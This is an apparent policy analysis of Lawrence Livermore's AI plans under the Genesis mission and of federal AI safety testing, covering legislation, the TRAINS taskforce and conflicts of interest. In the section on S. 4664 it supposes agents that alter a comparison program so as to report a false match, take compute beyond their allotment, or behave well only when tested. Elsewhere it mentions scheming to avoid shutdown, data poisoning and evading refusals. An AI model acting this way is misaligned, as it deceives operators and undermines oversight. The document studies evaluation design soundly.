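Bremer's slides take their title from Livermore's name for a system that would connect commercial AI models to the laboratories' simulations, data, experiments and factories. In an earlier version of the talk, from 2025, Bremer presented the system as part of a "Manhattan Project II", with $115 million in start-up money from NNSA and $150 million from the Office of Science. He asked for "executive demand for activation and funding now". The later version uses almost the same diagram but presents the system as part of Genesis. Livermore staff were therefore promoting something very similar to the Genesis platform before the president ordered it, although the slides don't show who designed it first.

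Under this plan, companies supply general reasoning ability, and DOE adds specialized models and the means to test ideas. Bremer expects simulation to remain essential for producing data about things nobody can observe directly and for planning experiments. He notes that large language models will not meet many of the laboratory's simulation needs.

The later slides schedule a basic working version for fiscal 2026. In 2027, groups of AI agents would steer their own work for several days at a time, and in 2028 they would run whole facilities. The slides also put the doubling of scientific productivity in 2028, much sooner than the decade DOE officials usually mention. This part of the plan looks unfinished, since another 2028 goal, "expansion of scale", is followed by a note to define it better.

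### Commercial models at Livermore

Livermore already uses commercial models for some of its work. In July 2025 Anthropic made its Claude chatbot available to the laboratory's entire staff of about 10,000, according to the company's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*. FedScoop reported that this followed a pilot and a March event where thousands of scientists learned about the technology, and that Livermore was also due to get a version with stricter government security. Anthropic later cited the rollout in *Genesis Mission partnership* and said it hoped to expand its work with DOE.

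The laboratories have put OpenAI models on an Nvidia system at Los Alamos for classified work. Livermore's Tarabay Antoun (2026) lists the system in *Science and Technology on a Mission*. When OpenAI announced the arrangement in January 2025, it said researchers from Livermore and Sandia would share the system.

The risk of relying on a company became clear on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use. Neither restriction was about Livermore's research, but *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (Axios, 2026) listed the laboratory among Claude's users. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson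 as saying that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

A federal judge temporarily blocked the president's order on 26 March. But in a separate case an appeals court refused to stop the Pentagon from labelling Anthropic a security risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The litigation was still open in May. The briefing suggests that Congress ask how hard and costly it is for an agency to switch models, which Livermore would also need to know.

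### Does this give the government independent AI?

In his slides on FASST, Stevens argued that regulating AI would require expertise "independent from the industry to be regulated", and that DOE could provide it. Having its own computers helps DOE stay independent, because a laboratory can train a model on secret data, or test someone else's model, without renting a company's machines. El Capitan is powerful enough to train a model that would have been among the world's best in 2024.

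A 66-day training run on the whole of El Capitan would stop its weapons simulations for more than two months. Livermore's AI plans could increase the competition for computing time, because they also rely on simulations to produce training data. Stevens proposed building separate machines for AI, and the new systems at Argonne and Oak Ridge partly do this for open science.

Tuolumne, Livermore's own alternative to El Capitan, is too small for this purpose. Training a model the size of Llama 3 there would take about 1,000 standard jobs of the maximum size. Even if managers waived the job limits and gave the training run the entire machine, it would take almost eight months.

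Only people with the right clearance could use a model trained on El Capitan using classified weapons data, so it would do little for a biologist or a civilian regulator. DOE would still need unclassified machines to serve them.

Dependence on vendors is harder to avoid. AMD and Nvidia supply the chips, and AI companies supply the most capable models. One of Bremer's slides is titled "We must not do this alone", and he argues that no single organization has enough expertise, good data or computing power. Livermore's approach is to work with several companies. Antoun lists continuing discussions with Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Google. Antoun also lists work to improve AMD's open software, which should make it easier to use chips other than Nvidia's.

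Having several suppliers makes it easier to replace one, but the laboratories still depend on suppliers. The OpenAI models at Los Alamos probably offer more protection than a cloud service, since a copy on a government computer could keep working if OpenAI cut off access. The laboratories would still need OpenAI for newer versions.

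## Testing AI for safety and security: what was promised and what Livermore does

Livermore and the other weapons laboratories already use commercial AI models, and DOE wants AI agents to run experiments, so the models need safety and security evaluations. These test for dangerous abilities, such as helping a person build a weapon, and for harmful behaviour, such as deceiving the operator. In 2023 President Biden ordered DOE to build tools for testing dangerous abilities, and a 2024 Senate bill would have extended the work to harmful behaviour. The Genesis order does not require work on either.

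### The 2023 order and FASST

Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave DOE 270 days, until late July 2024, to plan a set of evaluation tools and testbeds (facilities for rigorous, repeatable tests), and required it to carry out the plan as far as its budget allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to show whether a model could produce output that posed a nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy security threat. They also had to work on models slightly more capable than existing ones. DOE was to develop guardrails against output that posed these threats, and to consult companies, academics, civil society and outside evaluators where appropriate.

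DOE did at least some of this. Its slides on carrying out the order (Department of Energy, 2024) link to an initial risk assessment of AI in critical energy infrastructure and to a page on its testbeds. After the order was revoked in January 2025, DOE was no longer required to do this work, but it could still use whatever it had built.

FASST's promise was vaguer. One of its four pillars was titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI Models and Systems". *Response to DOE RFI* (Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero, 2024) quotes DOE's explanation that building large models would teach it how such systems behave at scale and help it "predict and manage emergent behaviors", meaning abilities or habits that appear as models grow. Stevens's argument that regulators need expertise independent of industry relied on the same idea. People who train models plausibly understand them better than people who only use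 them, but DOE was expressing a hope about what it would learn, which committed nobody to a particular test.

### The nine risks in S. 4664

The U.S. Senate bill that would have authorized FASST was more specific. It told DOE to run a programme to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI, in consultation with defence, intelligence, homeland security and commerce officials, and to classify the risks relevant to its work. The final text listed nine that DOE had to include. The first seven are things an AI system might be able to do:

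1. produce information at a given level of classification;
2. help produce nuclear weapons information;
3. help create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or threats to nonproliferation, infrastructure, the economy or energy;
4. help create malware and other serious cyber threats;
5. undermine public trust in AI or in national security;
6. deceive a human operator or a computer system, or otherwise act against their goals;
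7. act autonomously, with little or no human involvement, in ways that conflict with human intentions;
8. be vulnerable to hackers who compromise its data;
9. be vulnerable to any other emerging or unforeseen risk that the energy secretary identifies.

The Senate energy committee added the last two in November 2024.

Most of the first four items concern misuse, in which a person asks for something dangerous and the model helps. Testers can check for this by writing questions and having experts grade the answers, which is roughly what was intended in the 2023 order.

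Deception and unwanted autonomy can happen even when the user means no harm. Suppose a scientist asks an agent to adjust a simulation until it matches an experiment. If the agent changes the program that compares the two and then reports a match, it has deceived the scientist. If it takes computing time from another project to finish faster, and openly records doing so, it has acted against human intentions without deceiving anyone. A list of questions is unlikely to reveal either problem, so testers would have to give the agent long tasks with real tools and compare its report with a log of its actions. They would also have to consider whether it behaved well only because it recognized the test.

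The sixth risk is worded too broadly to use as written. A security team might want an AI system to fool a network's defences to find weaknesses, which would count as deceiving a computer system. DOE would have had to distinguish this from deception the operator did not ask for. Still, the bill would have made DOE study how models behave as well as what knowledge they contain, whereas the 2023 order's instructions for DOE's own tools did not mention deception or autonomy.

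The bill lapsed, and it would have been weak even if it had passed. Its risk programme set no standard for models to pass and did not require companies to submit them. DOE would have reported its findings to Congress each year.

### What the Genesis order requires

The White House order has a good deal to say about security. These are the clauses that come closest to a safety requirement.

| Clause | What DOE must do | What this protects |
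|---|---|---|
| 3(b) | Follow classification, supply chain and cybersecurity rules | The platform |
| 3(d) | Record where the first data and models came from, and plan cybersecurity for new datasets | Data and models |
| 3(e) | Review robotic laboratories, including the technical and operational standards they need | Possibly experiments |
| 5(c), opening | Arrange partnerships so that federal research assets stay secure | Research assets |
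| 5(c)(iii) | Control outside partners' access to data, models and computers | Secrets, privacy and controlled exports |
| 5(c)(iv) | Vet and authorize users | The platform and related research |
| 6 | Report each year on the platform, its users, research results and partnerships | Nothing directly |

Almost all of this is about keeping the wrong people out. None of it requires DOE to find out what a model would do for an authorized user with bad intentions, or whether an agent might mislead an honest user. Section 6 is titled "Evaluation and Reporting", but none of its six topics is model safety. Clause 3(a)(ii) mentions evaluation, but it refers to AI agents evaluating experiments.

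So the order neither requires DOE to test how models behave nor forbids it. DOE could, for example, include such tests in its standards for robotic laboratories or count them among the security "best practices" in clause 3(b). But a future secretary could drop them without violating the order.

This is a strange omission for a programme built around agents, because an agent connected to a robotic laboratory can act on its own mistakes. When a model only answers questions, a scientist may notice bad advice before acting on it.

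### Federal testing since 2024

The Commerce Department leads most of the documented federal testing. On 20 November 2024, its AI Safety Institute formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The members agreed to develop new tests, assess risks together and carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The subjects included nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names ten of the department's laboratories as founding members, including Livermore, but does not assign them individual tasks.

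TRAINS continued after the change of president. The institute, housed at the standards agency NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's updated announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

That month CAISI announced new agreements with AI developers that allow testing in classified settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part, according to NIST (2026). Developers often supply versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed. If a model with its safeguards in place refuses to answer a question about weapons, testers learn that the refusal works but not whether the model knows the answer. They need to know both, because users sometimes find ways around refusals. When it announced the agreements, CAISI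 had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, ExecutiveGov reported.

The Department of Energy says in *What is Super Intelligence?* that it also tests models, including adversarial testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and for cyber threats to the power grid. "Super Intelligence" here means AI. President Trump ordered agencies to use the new term in September 2026 (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

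The page is evidence that DOE still considers testing part of its job, but it includes no results and does not list the laboratories that do the work. Some of the text may be old, since the phrase "model thresholds and performance" already appeared in DOE's slides of September 2024.

### What Livermore has done

In spring 2024, shortly before DOE launched FASST, Livermore and the University of California held a workshop on AI safety. People from DOE laboratories, universities and companies met to align their strategies for making AI safe, according to the University of California Livermore Collaboration Center, which hosted it. EnterpriseAI (2024) also reported the workshop, under a headline about the urgency of safety measures. Neither notice mentions a test, standard or agreement resulting from the workshop.

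Bhavya Kailkhura, a staff scientist at Livermore, leads the "Safe and Responsible AI" research area of the lab's Data Science Institute. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery* says Kailkhura's team develops methods to evaluate models, stress-test them and align them (make them behave as people intend). The team works with specialists in materials, biology and energetics (explosives and similar materials).

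Kailkhura distinguishes attacks from honest mistakes. An adversary might poison a model's training data by planting false or misleading examples that change how the model behaves. A scientist might trust the model on a problem where it tends to fail. Such mistakes probably come up more often in a laboratory's daily work, and vetting users does not prevent them. In graduate school, Kailkhura studied how to make reliable decisions when some of the data are corrupt or deceptive.

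The profile describes aims but gives no experimental design or results, so it does not show how well the methods work. Livermore's other public examples of checking mostly use AI as a tool. In one, cameras and AI measure 3D-printed parts layer by layer, and the team tried the system on a component too large for an ordinary CT scanner (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory). This tests the part and provides little evidence about whether a general-purpose model is safe.

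Livermore's documented role in federal testing is therefore its membership of TRAINS. DOE describes its CBRN testing as the department's work, and Livermore's expertise alone does not justify crediting the lab with it. The lab's warhead designers would, however, be obvious people to ask about nuclear risks, and they may well be doing classified work on them.

### A bill to make testing compulsory

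CAISI's agreements are voluntary. On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require companies to take part in testing at DOE. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, Blumenthal argued that companies had rushed unsafe products to market, and Hawley said the risks were growing "unchecked and underreported".

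The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting rule. DOE would have 90 days to set up the evaluation programme. It could demand a model's code, training data and weights (its trained parameters). A company that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

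The bill does not set a safety standard that models must meet, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model even if it did badly in the tests. However, DOE would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

DOE would look for "scheming behavior", defined as deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding abilities or trying to avoid being shut down. This is narrower and more useful than the sixth risk in S. 4664. The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is much too wide because it includes any case where a system behaves contrary to its instructions. It would cover a chatbot that answers in French after its operator asked for English. DOE would have to ignore most such incidents to find the serious ones.

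Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced. The bill names no laboratory, so Livermore would have no guaranteed role even if the bill passed. Because it covers only models meant for commerce, it would probably exempt a model that Livermore trained for its own classified work.

### Advice on biological risks

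Hanke and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security sent DOE their advice on FASST in November 2024. They were most concerned about AI that could help recreate an extinct virus or design a new one capable of starting a pandemic. They would start with the outcome DOE wanted to prevent, then identify the abilities that would make it possible and the data that could give a model those abilities. Most biological data could stay public, but DOE would restrict certain kinds, such as data on how potential pandemic viruses spread or escape immunity, and let researchers with a legitimate need apply for access.

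For testing, Hanke and colleagues proposed four steps:

1. Define the dangerous abilities.
2. Decide what test score would be unacceptable, and what DOE would do about it.
3. Run repeatable tests before release, including trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't.
4. Apply the planned response, which could range from restricting access to stopping development.

The order of the steps matters because a developer that sets a limit after seeing the results will be tempted to set it just above its model's score.

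They also warned that testing could create dangerous information. They said DOE should not make a potential pandemic virus to see whether a model's design works, but could instead test whether the model can make a harmless microbe spread more easily. DOE should also consider models in combination, since one might design a sequence and another might help an automated laboratory make it.

There is little sign that DOE adopted the plan. The Genesis order's controls on data and users overlap with the advice, but they include no special category for pathogen data. The order also sets no limits for dangerous abilities and no response for when a model exceeds them. DOE's mention of model "thresholds" cannot have come from the advice because it was already in the September slides. Hanke and colleagues also recommended borrowing from a 2024 federal policy on risky pathogen research, which the government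 later withdrew.

The Institute for Law & AI raised that withdrawal as one of its concerns a year later. In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) pointed out that a platform combining biological data, powerful models and automated laboratories could speed up drug development but also make dangerous pathogens easier to enhance. Research with both possibilities is called dual-use. In May 2025 the president had told the White House science office to replace the withdrawn policy and update the rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Several of these updates were still unfinished when Genesis began.

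Sokhansanj and Arnold supported the mission and saw it as a chance to finish the rules, but they identified a gap that the rules might not close. The government can set conditions on research it funds, but a private scientist could take a federal model or dataset and do the laboratory work independently. DOE can limit this by controlling access to its models and data, but it can't write the missing national policy, so closing the gap depends partly on the White House.

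### Could Livermore judge AI independently?

The case for involving Livermore is that some tests need people who know classified information. Hanke and colleagues note that a non-expert cannot easily tell whether a model's instructions for a biological weapon are accurate, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. The same is true of nuclear weapons. If a chatbot confidently described a warhead, an ordinary tester might raise the alarm over nonsense, or overlook one correct detail that should never have become public. A Livermore designer could tell which details were correct. An AI company usually could not include the right answers in its own test.

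Livermore has a conflict of interest in testing AI. Its staff promoted FASST, one of them is now the technical director of Genesis, and the laboratory has given a commercial chatbot to its whole workforce. If testers found that Genesis agents often deceived their operators, the finding could delay a programme that Livermore people help to lead. The testers might report it anyway, and engineers often know best where their own systems fail. But outsiders would have to trust what they reported, especially if the results were classified.

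The laboratory also advises legislators. *AI in Eight Pages* (Giera, Gonzales and Donnison, 2026) introduces AI to California lawmakers. Brian Giera, who co-wrote it, also leads the work on inspecting 3D-printed parts with AI. The Livermore Lab Foundation, which supports the laboratory's research, funded the guide, and a foundation connected to the California Chamber of Commerce backed it. The guide argues for safeguards that promote transparency, safety and accountability without being too restrictive, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL, CFCE and Livermore Lab Foundation release AI primer for state lawmakers*. That position is reasonable, and the guide discloses its funding, but one would expect the same position from an organization that builds AI and a group that represents business.

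This conflict of interest is much greater when Livermore judges its own agents or those of Genesis than when it tests a company's model. When it checks a company's model for nuclear secrets, it has little to gain from calling a dangerous model safe, though it may not want to upset a supplier. It could even overstate the danger, because a weapons laboratory may benefit when the government thinks a threat is serious.

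DOE's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had a similar problem because it both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974, after years of complaints that the commission was too close to the industry. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would risk repeating this problem by putting the testing programme inside the department that runs Genesis. The bill calls for independent third-party assessments, but only "to the extent feasible".

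TRAINS is a better arrangement for commercial models, because the Commerce Department chairs it and the laboratories contribute expertise without having the final say. For Genesis, Livermore and Los Alamos could test each other's agents, much as they already review each other's work on warheads. But both answer to NNSA, so a cleared evaluator from outside DOE would still need to see the results.
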